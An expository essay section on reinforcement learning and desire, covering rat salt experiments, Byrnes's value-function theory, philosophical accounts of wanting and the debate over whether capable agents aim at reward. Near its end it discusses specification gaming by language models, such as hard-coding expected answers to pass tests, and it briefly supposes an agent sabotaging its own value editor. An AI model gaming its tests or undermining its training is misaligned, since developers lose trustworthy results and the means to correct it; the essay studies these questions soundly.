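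Another difficulty is a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, in which salt-starved rats immediately pressed a lever more, even though the drink was some distance away. During training, one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For half the rats, the lever opened the salt-water door while the other door opened by itself, and for the rest it was the other way round. Both groups pressed equally, although the first group should have pressed more if the rats were pressing to get salt. Byrnes concludes that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which made them eager to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to do.

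He explains the nibbling in the 2013 experiment similarly. In nature, salt water usually enters a rat's mouth because of something the rat is doing, so it makes sense for a prediction of something good to strengthen whatever the rat is thinking about. When a lever comes out of the wall, this makes the rat chew it pointlessly. The explanation is plausible, but it could fit many kinds of behaviour.

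The claim about fading predictions is also less firm than the rest. One reader commented that it could mean several things, for example that the salt predictor learns more slowly about distant events, or that it never responds strongly to them however long it trains. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, since some bodily predictions do extend further into the future, at least in people. After Dickinson gagged, just the idea of watermelon would presumably have made him feel sick.

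Another objection concerns what the experiment shows about training. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a post he has since replaced, Byrnes (2020) wrote that the genome was "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they need it, and had succeeded. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that evolution had selected only for reproductive success, which the rats have no concept of. He added that they ended up with complicated machinery that seems simple to us only because we share it. Byrnes answered that he was comparing the programmer to the genome, which builds the circuits that steer a learning system, rather than to evolution. Both can be right, because innate circuits can give a learner a specific want, as they seem to have done here, even if the process that produced the circuits selected for something else.

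### How far ahead do people plan?

The agents in earlier sections imagine a few steps and use a value function for everything after that. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) call this strategy "plan-until-habit", and in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* they tested whether people use it. Thirty people each made about 400 trips through a three-stage task. A choice between two pictures led to one of two middle states, and a second choice led from there to one of four end states. Each choice had its common result 70% of the time and a rare one otherwise. Only one end state at a time held a point, which moved after about five trips.

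What someone does after winning a point shows how far ahead they planned. Suppose their first choice leads to its usual middle state, which then leads to a rare end state where they win a point. That end state is easier to reach through the other middle state, so a person who plans all the way should change their first choice. A person who looks only one step ahead remembers that the middle state they visited turned out well and repeats the first choice to get back to it.

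| Results on the last, rewarded trip | Plans all the way | Plans one step, then uses stored values | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeats first choice | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common, rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, common | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare, rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

Half of the participants had 2 seconds to make each response, and the other half had 0.7 seconds. Those with more time relied more on full planning. After rewarded trips, those with less time relied more on stored values from the middle stage, but after unrewarded trips the two groups didn't differ in this. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit, without pure habit, best explained the first choices. A person who stopped after one step without using stored values would have had no preference between the first two pictures, because neither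 gives an immediate reward.

The groups were small, and the evidence for a difference between them after rewarded trips was only moderately strong (P = 0.034). People also learned their stored values in a single laboratory task, so the experiment doesn't show how they combine planning with values learned over years. Still, it is direct evidence that people sometimes score a plan the way a planning agent with a critic does. Time pressure shortened their planning horizon, which gave their learned values more influence over the choice.

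### Wanting, liking and dopamine

Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist behind the salt experiment, puts "wanting" in quotation marks to give it a narrower sense than the one used so far. He means the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts at a given moment, also called incentive salience. He calls the pleasure of the reward itself "liking". According to Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, large, robust brain systems that use dopamine produce "wanting", while smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine produce "liking". One can therefore occur without the other, and in their theory of addiction, drugs make "wanting" excessive.

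The salt experiment doesn't clearly distinguish between them. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearance, over 80% of the rats made movements associated with pleasure, though they had not yet tasted any salt in their new state. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that activity in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons rose to several times its normal level when the rats both lacked salt and saw the lever. Dayan and Berridge report that lack of salt alone had no significant effect there.

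Byrnes's valence resembles "wanting" (incentive salience) more than "liking". Valence and "wanting" can both change immediately when the state of the body changes, and both can move an animal towards something that gives it little pleasure. But valence applies to any thought, even an unexciting step in a calculation, rather than mostly to cues and rewards as incentive salience does. Byrnes treats pleasure separately, as the ground truth that trains the valence predictor, much as an electric shock trains a predictor of pain.

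On the usual account, dopamine's rapid rises and falls are the brain's TD error. Berridge and Robinson (1998) disputed this early on in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. Based on a review and their own study of animals that had lost dopamine, they concluded that dopamine is responsible for incentive salience, not for pleasure or for learning about rewards.

More recent disputes are about what the learning signal represents. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued from recordings in mice that dopamine doesn't carry a prediction error. They proposed that it helps the animal look back from a reward to find its probable cause. Lechen Qian and colleagues challenged this in 2025. When they gave mice extra rewards between trials, the response to a cue weakened if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue came before them. The look-back model didn't predict this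 difference, but a TD model did, provided that it represented the time between trials suitably. If the TD account is wrong, the brain's learned values are less like a critic than they seemed, but the finding that rats need to taste sugar water when thirsty would still hold.

### From brains to machines

These experiments are hard to compare with tests on machines because the reward changed in different ways. In the LoCA test, the experimenters rewrote the reward function. In the salt experiment, the innate rule that strong salt is bad unless the body lacks salt presumably stayed the same, and the drugs changed only the rule's input. The rats' success shows that they could respond well to a bodily state they had never been in, but it doesn't show that they could work out a new rule.

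Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* that animals, unlike video game agents, don't receive a score through a separate channel. The taste of an apple is only an observation, and the animal has to work out its worth internally. In one theory they discuss, a reward is the amount by which an event brings the body closer to its desired state. If an animal is short of one unit of food and three of water, its straight-line distance from the desired state is about 3.16. A unit of water reduces this distance by 0.93 and a unit of food by only 0.16. If the animal were instead short of three units of food and one of water, the reward would be 0.93 for food and 0.16 for water.

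One could treat hunger as part of the environment and keep the textbook definitions, but Juechems and Summerfield find this less convincing for moods and moral attitudes, which also change what a hamburger is worth to someone. Where to draw the boundary around an animal's reward function is partly a theoretical choice, whereas an engineer can usually point to the line of code that issues an artificial agent's reward.

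Behaviour is also weak evidence about mechanisms. Byrnes doesn't rank devaluation experiments highly for learning about the brain, because he can usually think of several quite different explanations for each result. He prefers evidence about which neurons connect to which, or about what an animal does after damage to a particular brain area. Researchers also took many of their candidate explanations from RL. Keramati and colleagues, for example, borrowed the idea of planning to a limited depth from artificial systems and then found that people's choices fitted it.

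Animals having an innate scoring rule doesn't mean that a machine has one. MuZero learns its reward predictions from the rewards it has received, so in the rats' place it would have no particular basis for predicting that strong salt would become good. Engineers could build an agent with two layers, one that makes separate predictions and one that combines them using a rule. Byrnes likes this idea because people could read the predictions and change the agent's motives immediately by adjusting the rule. He says he has no detailed plan for which predictions to include or how to train them.

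## Is the value function what the agent wants?

Machines and animals sometimes act on a learned estimate and get little reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes argues from the mechanism behind such choices that a planning agent generally isn't trying to maximise its reward. He reasons that the agent can't use the reward function to score an imagined future, so it has to choose between plans using a learned score, and that the score it chooses by determines what it wants.

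Whether an agent can calculate the reward for an imagined outcome directly depends on its design. PETS plans with a reward formula written by its designers, and AlphaZero can score any finished game it imagines. Abram Demski thought designers should give a planner direct access to the reward function because learning it "is asking for trouble", though he added that writing it by hand is asking for trouble too. Byrnes replied that direct access is often impossible. If the reward depends on whether a person will be pleased with the work, the agent has to predict the person's reaction, and the prediction may be wrong.

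The second step follows from the first in any agent whose designers built planning into it. Byrnes contrasts these agents with model-free ones, in which a trained network may or may not learn to plan. Vladimir Mikulik, an AI safety researcher, used the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward" to sum up the worry that if such a network does learn to plan, its goal may not match the reward that trained it. Byrnes argues that the slogan still holds when engineers write the planner themselves.

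The third step is a definition, and most of the disagreement is about whether to accept it.

### An agent and its editor

Byrnes pictures the system as an agent and a "little demon" that edits the agent's desires. The agent starts with no desires. After each experience, the demon compares the resulting reward with how much the agent desired what happened, and changes the desire to reduce the gap. In RL terms, the agent consists of the world model, the reward model, the value function and the planner, and the demon is the learning rule.

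Suppose the agent has 10 points of desire for something that turns out to bring a reward of −5. If each update closes half the gap between the desire and the reward, the desire drops to 2.5 after one experience and to −1.25 after two. The agent will therefore willingly go back once more after the first reward of −5, because between updates it acts on its current desires.

According to Byrnes, only the agent and the editor together form a reward maximiser. Thinking can make the agent's predictions consistent, but only the editor can tie the agent's desires to particular things in the world. An agent that understood this might come to welcome the editor or try to sabotage it.

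The claim about the pair is only roughly true. An editor corrects only desires for things the agent tries, so the agent that undervalued the walk through three rooms could have kept taking the immediate 0.3 forever. Some agents have no editor by the time they act. The copy of KataGo that lost to its attacker was frozen, so its training to win was over, but it still searched for moves and chose between them.

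### A want or a belief about reward?

Someone who picks restaurants by their stars in a guidebook wants good food and uses the stars only as evidence of it. One could say the same of an agent that chooses by its value function. The value function estimates the return, so on this view the agent wants the return, even if the estimate is bad.

The can-collecting robot gives some support to this objection. With a reliable charger, its best choice on a low battery was to recharge. Suppose the charger starts to fail half the time, and the battery stays low when it does. Once the robot has learned this, the correct value of a high battery falls from 13.8 to 11.8. On a low battery, waiting for cans is now worth 10 and recharging 9.8, so the robot waits. If its value function is what it wants, its wants have changed. Most people would say that it wants cans as much as ever and has learned something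 about chargers. The value function depends on both how the world works and how good things are, while the reward function covers only how good things are.

Byrnes can answer that the robot is unlike the diner. The diner has some idea of good food apart from the stars, so she stops using the guidebook if she hears that its critic took bribes. An agent that has only a table of values can't discount them in this way, because it doesn't store them as claims about reward that it could check against anything else.

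We can test this by teaching the agent that a reward has changed and checking whether it corrects its other value estimates before it gets new rewards for the choices they govern. In the LoCA experiments, the agent that recomputed all its values from its model made these corrections. The agent that updated only the value of its current state kept following values that its own reward model contradicted. Only the first agent treated its values rather like estimates of something beyond themselves, so the objection succeeds against some designs but not others.

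Demski came to read Byrnes's value function as expected utility, in the version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed. Their theory gives every event a desirability, instead of starting from a list of utilities for final outcomes. An event's desirability must equal the average desirability of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If a trip to the candy store is worth 5 when the store is open and −1 when it is closed, and there is an 80% chance that it is open, the trip is worth 3.8. Once the estimates have settled, the textbook value of a state is the desirability of ending up in that state. Plans and other events have desirabilities too.

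Expected utility changes when the odds change, so this reading fits the robot with the bad charger. It fits Byrnes's picture of people less well. On this reading, someone who is certain that going to the gym means both keeping her resolution and putting up with the smell must find the trip equally desirable under either description. Byrnes expects her not to, because the crude process that edits her values leaves her with inconsistent desires.

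### Refusing an addictive drug

Byrnes's favourite evidence comes from people. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The reward function would score taking the drug as good, the value function scores it as bad, and "the value function wins". Some people go further. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. Byrnes describes them as essentially editing their reward function to agree with their value function.

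The trouble with the example is that the two functions are answering different questions. Suppose an ordinary day has a reward of 0, and taking the drug gives 10 today and −1 on every later day. With γ at 0.95, the later days add up to −19, so taking the drug is worth −9. A perfectly accurate value function would refuse it. There is no more conflict here than when the can robot gives up an immediate reward to recharge. (With γ at 0.9, the later days add up to only −9, and the same accurate value function would accept.)

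To get a real conflict, we have to change the case so that the drug gives 10 every day with no ill effects, making a lifetime of it worth 200. Anyone who still refuses has a value function that is wrong by the standard of her reward function. Perhaps she has learned to dread losing interest in her family, and the dread extends to this drug even though its reward would outweigh the loss. Her estimate will stay wrong because only taking the drug would correct it. Byrnes needs a case like this, and plenty of people would say they'd refuse, but the drug is imaginary.

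Real refusals are hard to interpret. When researchers asked people addicted to heroin whether they would accept it on prescription, almost half said no, and several trials of prescribed heroin failed to recruit enough participants. These people knew the drug's reward from experience, so ignorance doesn't explain their refusal, but they may have expected more reward in the long run from quitting.

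Disulfiram is better evidence than refusal, though not quite for the reason Byrnes gives. The pill changes what follows a drink but not the innate rule that nausea is bad. It's odd, though, that anyone needs the pill. Suppose that in the morning a man scores drinking tonight at −3 and staying sober at 0. If he would score them the same way in the evening, he'd stay sober without a pill. He takes it because he expects to score drinking at 2 once the bottle is in front of him. Nothing unforeseen happens in between, so the two scores for drinking can't both be correct estimates of the same long-run reward.

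By Byrnes's definition, in the morning the man wants to stay sober, at night he wants to drink, and both wants are real. That seems a fair description. The argument is weaker for a medicine that also reduces craving, because someone with perfectly consistent values could have reason to take it.

### Values hidden behind the reward

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that such an agent need not be a reward maximiser, but gives a different account of its values. He proposes that people have a model of their own reward function and keep improving it. Their values are a hidden variable in this model, which they can infer but not observe. Reward usually comes from things that match a person's values, but it can have other causes. The model can therefore represent heroin as something that "hacks" the reward function and produces reward unconnected to value.

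In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries escamoles and enjoys the taste, so he concludes that they are good. Then somebody tells him they are ant larvae. He feels disgust, a negative reward, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Somebody else tells him they are healthy, and he raises his estimate again with no new reward, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth. He would have felt disgust whatever his values were, so he partly discounts it.

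Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that an activity matches his values. If it does, he has a 90% chance of a strong reward, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. A strong reward then raises his estimate to 90%. But if the activity is taking heroin, he expects a strong reward whether or not it matches his values, so getting one leaves his estimate at 50%.

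A TD learner has no such defence, because it learns from an unexpected reward in the same way whether the reward came from friendship or from a drug. Unlike plain TD learning, Wentworth's account therefore predicts that a person who understands how a drug works will not come to value it more by taking it. But people who understand opioids do become addicted to them, so at least part of what drives behaviour doesn't work as Wentworth describes.

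Byrnes replied by asking what connects the hidden variable to decisions. Something in the brain must score possible actions so that we do exactly those it scores highly. If a variable in the world model does this, it isn't clear what would select that variable over another, or what would happen if the world model contained no suitable variable. Byrnes thinks the value function is in the striatum, separate from the world model, which is in the cortex. An adult's world model may include a model of her value function, but that model is not the value function itself, just as her mental image of her arm is not her arm. Young children and fish may have no such model.

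In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes explains why someone might avoid heroin by distinguishing real from imagined valence. Someone who says "I would be so incredibly angry" is imagining great anger while her heart beats only slightly faster. Likewise, a person can predict that she would crave heroin after trying it, but the thought of trying it now has negative valence, so she drops the idea.

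The exchange changed Wentworth's mind on one point. He had believed that people's estimates of their values directly drive their decisions. But people sometimes knowingly act against their values, which wouldn't happen if their own best estimates were in control. He tentatively concluded that neither values nor estimated values connect directly to moment-to-moment decisions. He still had many doubts about what distinguishes the hidden variable, and guessed that the part of the brain that models values has a lot of built-in structure.

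This concession removes most of the disagreement with Byrnes about what makes people act. The hidden variable still serves as an account of what people are trying to find out when they ask themselves what they really want.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx reached a similar view in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), starting from a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. In standard RL, the agent learns from reward, and reward also defines what it should achieve. If reward in people is an innate signal triggered by food, sex and injury, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best possible life is spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how we learned those goals without already having something to aim at.

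His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. He compares them to signals from the retina, which inform us about distance but are not what we see. On this view, a reward that someone manufactures by pressing a button is like an optical illusion, which we can disregard once we know how it works. Basic value need not be real, since we can explain the mind of a man who pursues holiness even if nothing in the world is holy.

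Simple TD learning can find the hidden quantity if the signal is right on average. De Font-Reaulx also gives a case where it can't, in which the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the learner ends up tracking sugar. To do better, it would need some prior idea of how sugar skews the signal, which is close to the built-in structure that Wentworth had to guess at. If a mind only ever acts on the sugar signal, it is hard to see what makes healthy eating its target.

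### The reward theory of desire

In *Desire*, Timothy Schroeder (2006) sorts philosophers' theories of desire by what they treat as essential: that desires lead to action, that satisfying them gives pleasure, or that they let us learn from reward. The action theory is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that theory, someone who desires tea is disposed to get some, and any pleasant feelings about tea are a side effect. Byrnes uses "desire" in a similar sense, but also requires the disposition to correspond to a working part of the agent.

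Schroeder defends the learning answer in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to treat it as a reward, so that noticing it contributes to a learning signal. In *Can machines have desires?*, Juanda Tan sets out the case for this theory and applies it to actor-critic agents. One argument uses imaginary creatures, the Weather Watchers, who can't move but hope for sun and dread storms. They seem to have desires although they aren't disposed to do anything.

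Tan also draws on an experiment in which people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but wouldn't do this for salt water. Tan takes this to show that something can be a reward without giving pleasure. The result does count against the pleasure theory, but pressing a lever is an action, so the experiment doesn't show whether action or learning is the essence of desire.

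Applied to RL, the learning theory implies that the reward function determines what an agent wants. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the reward a brain registers at a given moment (R in the TD error), rather than the reward it expects (V). Consider an addict whose brain registers a reward of 4 from each dose but keeps predicting 9. Even if they agreed about everything happening in her brain, Byrnes would say that the strength of her desire matches the predicted 9, because that prediction moves her to act, while Arpaly and Schroeder would say that it matches only the 4 and the rest is a faulty prediction.

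The two theories give different answers about what the CoinRun agent desires. If learning is switched on, touching the coin still produces a reward, so on the learning theory the agent desires the coin, even as it runs past it. On the action theory, it desires something like the end of the level. Once its designers switch learning off, the learning theory seems to imply that the agent desires nothing, since no event can teach it anything. That implication is odd, because the agent still skilfully dodges obstacles to get somewhere.

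Some philosophers don't identify what an agent wants with either the value function or the reward function alone. Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, calls a person's reward function their most fundamental values, because they learned their other values from it and would have learned different ones in other circumstances. On this view, food and some kinds of company are innate rewards, while people learn to value books and particular friendships. But Butlin also counts desires, choices and learned action values as ways of valuing, and he doubts that people have a single reward function, since several learning systems in the brain may each use their own. Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying our values with either expected value or intrinsic reward leaves something out.

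Butlin's work on artificial agents sets several standards, and wanting in Byrnes's sense is one of the easier ones to meet. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that RL systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search forward with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Desire is a harder standard to meet. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, explains his argument with the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he can but sees nothing good about doing so. Something in him plainly makes him turn radios on, yet it seems wrong to say that he desires them to be on.

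Butlin concludes that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make desires cohere, for instance by grounding them all in common reward signals. On this view, reward can help make desires cohere without being what the agent desires. The view also shows how little Byrnes's definition requires, since Radioman wants to turn on radios by that definition. Byrnes could accept this, because his definition is the right one for predicting what Radioman will do in a room full of radios.

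A further question is whether anything feels good or bad to such a system. In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers AlphaGo's value network, which evaluates possible positions and so influences the next move. During the game, there is no reward signal and the network does not learn. Butlin sees no reason to think that ongoing RL training is necessary for a state to be a candidate for good or bad experience, though the state would also have to be conscious.

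### Other parts that influence the choice

Even if we accept that the scores an agent uses to choose determine what it wants, the value function is only part of the answer. Within the planning horizon, the reward model also scores plans, and an error in that model, like DreamerV2's outdated estimate of T1, would mislead even a planner with a perfect value function. Byrnes's definition of desires is broad enough to include the reward model, and his conclusion still holds if we read "value function" as "learned scores".

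The part of the agent that proposes plans is a harder case, because a value function can rank only the plans that reach it. AlphaZero's policy network, for example, keeps some moves from ever reaching the value function. In people, the part that proposes plans also holds beliefs about the person, and a reader of Byrnes's work argued that this could shift control away from the value function.

Byrnes describes the human value function as something like a big table that gives each element of a thought a good or bad score and adds up the scores. "I'll get up and eat that candy" might get 3 for the candy and −1 for getting up when tired, for a total of 2, so the person gets up. If plans accompanied by the thought "this will advance my goals" have usually turned out well, the table will come to give that thought a high score, say 10. If two people have identical tables, but one believes she is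 meant to be a doctor and the other a musician, the 10 goes to medical school in one case and to the conservatoire in the other. The reader argued that the value function would then mostly pass on the world model's judgements, and the goals that organise the person's life would be stored as beliefs.

Byrnes answered that thoughts about oneself are scored the same way as thoughts about candy. The world model predicts whether picking the lock on a cabinet will lead to candy, and the value function determines whether that is appealing. If plans labelled "my goals" kept leading to less reward than expected, the label's score would fall. The reader had already allowed for this, but pointed out that it happens only where there are rewards to correct the score, and that in unfamiliar situations the agent's beliefs about itself could lead it to do anything.

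Both descriptions can be true of the same person. The label motivates her because of the table, and her beliefs determine what she applies it to. Predicting her choice of career would require knowing both the table and her beliefs, and the beliefs might well be more informative.

### Which disagreements are about the word?

Disagreements about mechanism are those that an experiment, or a look at the program, could settle in principle. The parties have fewer of these than they seem to. None of them thinks that a reward function scores an imagined plan by itself, and none denies that it shapes what the agent learns.

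| Point in dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Can the planner apply the real reward rule to imagined events? | Reading the program; in animals, tracing the innate circuits that respond to predictions |
| Does the agent treat its values as estimates it can correct? | Changing one reward and watching choices it hasn't retried |
| Does a reward still raise learned values when the agent knows it has an artificial cause? | Giving such a reward to agents that do and don't know the cause |
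| Do beliefs about one's own goals steer choices? | Changing the beliefs while leaving the learned scores alone |
| Is an over-predicted reward a strong desire or a mistake about a weak one? | Only a choice of definition |
| Does an agent that has stopped learning still want anything? | Only a choice of definition |

The definitions suit different purposes. Byrnes's use of "want" is the most convenient for predicting what an agent will do in the near term, because that prediction should be based on the agent's learned scores. A prediction of how it will behave after another year of training should also take the reward function into account, since the scores will move towards it wherever the agent gathers enough experience.

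## Does a more capable agent come to aim at reward itself?

As an agent gains experience, its learned scores may move closer to the true values, and a capable agent may also work out what earns it reward. Some researchers expect such an agent to eventually pursue reward itself. Others think this confuses what trains an agent with what the agent pursues. They have argued about it mostly in online discussions since 2022, often without agreeing on what "aiming at reward" would mean.

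### Turner's thesis

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in RL theory, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. He meant that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also meant that a reward function changes the agent, so we shouldn't read it as a statement of how good different outcomes are. He analysed model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent acts and the training procedure makes rewarded actions more likely. He expected to reach similar conclusions about most model-based agents, but didn't argue for them in detail.

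Turner gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste produces reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person wasn't thinking about reward, the reward can't strengthen any thought about reward. Similarly, an agent that earns reward by putting away trash in a blue room could in principle learn to seek reward, but it could also learn to seek blue walls, and Turner saw no reason to single out reward.

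One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward.

This reply shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed. To show that it is unlikely, Turner also needed to claim that an agent will learn to care about things like trash before it has any concept of reward. That is plausible for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but language models don't start out that way.

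He also proposed a test under which an agent is a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, even if it has no explicit internal idea of reward.

### What is AlphaZero after?

Turner later agreed that a planner optimises reward if it gets most of its strength from searching imagined lines of play and scoring their ends with explicit reward. But he denied that AlphaZero as a whole optimises reward, because its search relies mostly on a learned evaluation of unfinished positions. AlphaZero might instead be optimising something that correlated with reward during training, such as winning or capturing pieces.

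Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disagreed. He argued that if AlphaZero searched for long enough, it would reach the end of every possible game and score each one by its true result, so errors in the network would no longer affect its choice of moves. He compared the network to a cache, which stores past results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, but doesn't change what the program computes.

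Branwen also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win more secure, and take big risks when they are behind. This is what we'd expect from a program that pursues a higher chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

That is good evidence against the idea that AlphaZero aims at capturing pieces. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero aims at winning or at the reward for winning, because in ordinary chess the two always come together. To separate them, we could change how the search scores finished games, so that a loss counts as 1 and a win as −1, and leave the networks unchanged. AlphaZero would presumably play to win until its search could reach the end of the game, and then try to lose.

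The comparison with a cache also has a weakness, because a cache returns what the full computation would have returned. KataGo's network misjudged rings of stones so badly that even very long searches often failed to save the game. When another participant brought up KataGo's losses, Branwen replied that model-free programs tend to be even more vulnerable. That may be so, but it doesn't show that a practical amount of search will correct the errors.

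### The two-armed bandit

Branwen's other objection is that model-free training can itself produce an agent that tracks reward. His example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The left arm always pays 1 and the right arm pays nothing, so a simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If its designers then stop training it and swap the arms' payouts, the network keeps pulling left forever and earns nothing. Turner's description fits this network well, because past reward has left it with only a habit.

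Training it again would help only slowly. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, could store the network's preference for the left arm as a single number θ, with p as the resulting probability of pulling left:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

After a pull that earns reward R, the update with step size α is

left: θ ← θ + α·R·(1 − p)

right: θ ← θ − α·R·p

A reward of 0 changes nothing, so the network learns nothing from its failures on the left. If p is 0.99 and α is 1, it pulls right about once in 100 tries, and its first success raises the chance of pulling right from 1% to only about 2.6%. On average, it needs about 165 pulls before right becomes the likelier choice. (Many versions compare the reward with an expected level, so that a disappointing pull does weaken the habit.)

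Now suppose the designers use the same training method on a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and include its past rewards in its input. They train it through many swaps and then freeze its weights. When they swap the arms again, the network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly switches. It has learned to infer from its recent rewards whether a swap has happened.

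Branwen's figure of five is only illustrative, but simple assumptions can produce it. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad one 25%. Each miss on the left arm, which had been the good one, is then three times as likely if the arms have swapped as if they haven't. If the network starts with odds of 1 to 100 that they have just swapped, four misses in a row raise the odds to 81 to 100, and five raise them to 243 to 100. After five misses, the right arm is therefore more likely to give a reward. If another input showed which arm was good, the network could learn to switch before it had missed.

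The example shows that we can't tell from an agent's training method whether the agent will track reward. Branwen accepts that this works in both directions, since designers can also train a network with fixed habits, which needs little compute, to copy a planner that needs much more. But the example doesn't show that the recurrent network wants reward rather than the arm that produces it. Once the network's weights are frozen, reward is just another number it observes, and in all its experience high numbers have coincided with good arms.

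### Does better prediction lead to reward?

Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks Turner's thesis doesn't apply to the systems we should worry about most. Capable agents will plan, and he thinks people already plan for reward, but badly. The better an agent gets at predicting future reward, the more closely its choices should match those of a reward maximiser. He concludes that reward is the optimisation target for a smart enough RL system.

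But people don't seem to behave this way. They sacrifice themselves for others, and they usually say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of the best possible experiences. Herd's explanation is that we predict how rewarding a choice will be by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding they seem, so our family's suffering after we enter the machine could outweigh everything else.

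Suppose a woman's ordinary life would bring a return of 100 and the machine would bring 200. She predicts the machine's pleasures correctly but subtracts 150 for her family's grief, so she scores it at 50 and stays out. As a prediction of reward, subtracting 150 is a mistake, because she will never feel the grief once she is in the machine. If her distress beforehand lowers her return by only 5, an accurate planner would score the machine at 195 and go in.

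Another participant replied that some very rational people give up reward when it conflicts with what they value most. Even if cleverer people were slightly more inclined to pursue pleasure, that wouldn't make reward the goal of human choice, just as classical music wouldn't be the goal of musical taste even if clever people were more likely to prefer it to K-pop.

The woman could also say that the 150 was never a prediction of her own feelings. She knows that she won't feel the grief, and she objects to her family's suffering anyway. If she keeps the 150 after someone has explained this to her, it isn't working as an estimate of reward, whatever process produced it. Refusals of an imaginary machine are weak evidence about what people would do, and Turner himself suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But Herd's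 argument requires the 150 to shrink as she gets better at thinking, which might not happen.

The effect of greater capability depends on which predictions improve. A better reward model would push the woman towards the machine, provided that its predictions affected her score. A better world model wouldn't necessarily do so, because if the 150 didn't change, she would get better at protecting her family and avoiding the machine. Herd's claim is most likely to hold for agents that accurately estimate the sum of future rewards and choose the action with the highest estimate, since such agents maximise reward almost by definition. The others dispute whether a capable agent will be like that.

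### Three claims about reward

"A capable agent optimises reward" could mean that its behaviour earns a lot of reward, that its value estimates converge on the true values, or that it represents reward and aims at it. Participants in the debate often argue for one of these claims and against another.

An agent's behaviour earns high reward only if training worked and new situations resemble the old ones. Its aim can be almost anything that correlated with reward in training. For example, the network that always pulled the left arm earned the highest possible reward until the arms swapped.

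Convergence of the value estimates requires much more, above all enough experience of every state that matters and an environment that doesn't keep changing. Byrnes doesn't expect a very capable agent to have either in the real world, where there are far too many actions to try and many are irreversible. Turner similarly argues that a person whose learning algorithm was sure to find the most rewarding behaviour would be driven to cross the world for cocaine, whereas real learners never try most things.

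An agent could have perfect value estimates without any concept of reward. The agent in the three rooms, for example, had no record of what its values were about. But an agent whose values were right for every possible state, including those in which it gets reward without doing its task, would pass Turner's test and count as a reward optimiser. Branwen's argument about endless search is strongest as an argument that an agent's values would converge in this way.

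An agent that aims at reward in the third sense must represent the reward, or whatever gives it, as something separate from the task. Its choices must also change when only its beliefs about what earns reward change. It doesn't need a value function, and it may not earn much reward, since it could be wrong about what is rewarded. Recent experiments on language models bear most directly on the claim that agents aim at reward in this sense.

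### Language models and their graders

When developers train a language model by RL, a grader scores each answer, often by running tests on the model's code. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of these models don't use a critic when they act, so we don't need to ask whether their value estimates converge. They can still have beliefs about the grader, because their training data before RL includes a great deal of text about reward and AI.

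By 2025, Turner had accepted that this undermined his argument about timing. If a model already has thoughts about reward, training can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard RL won't produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. A model that does this has found an unintended solution, but the cheating alone doesn't show whether the model cared about the reward.

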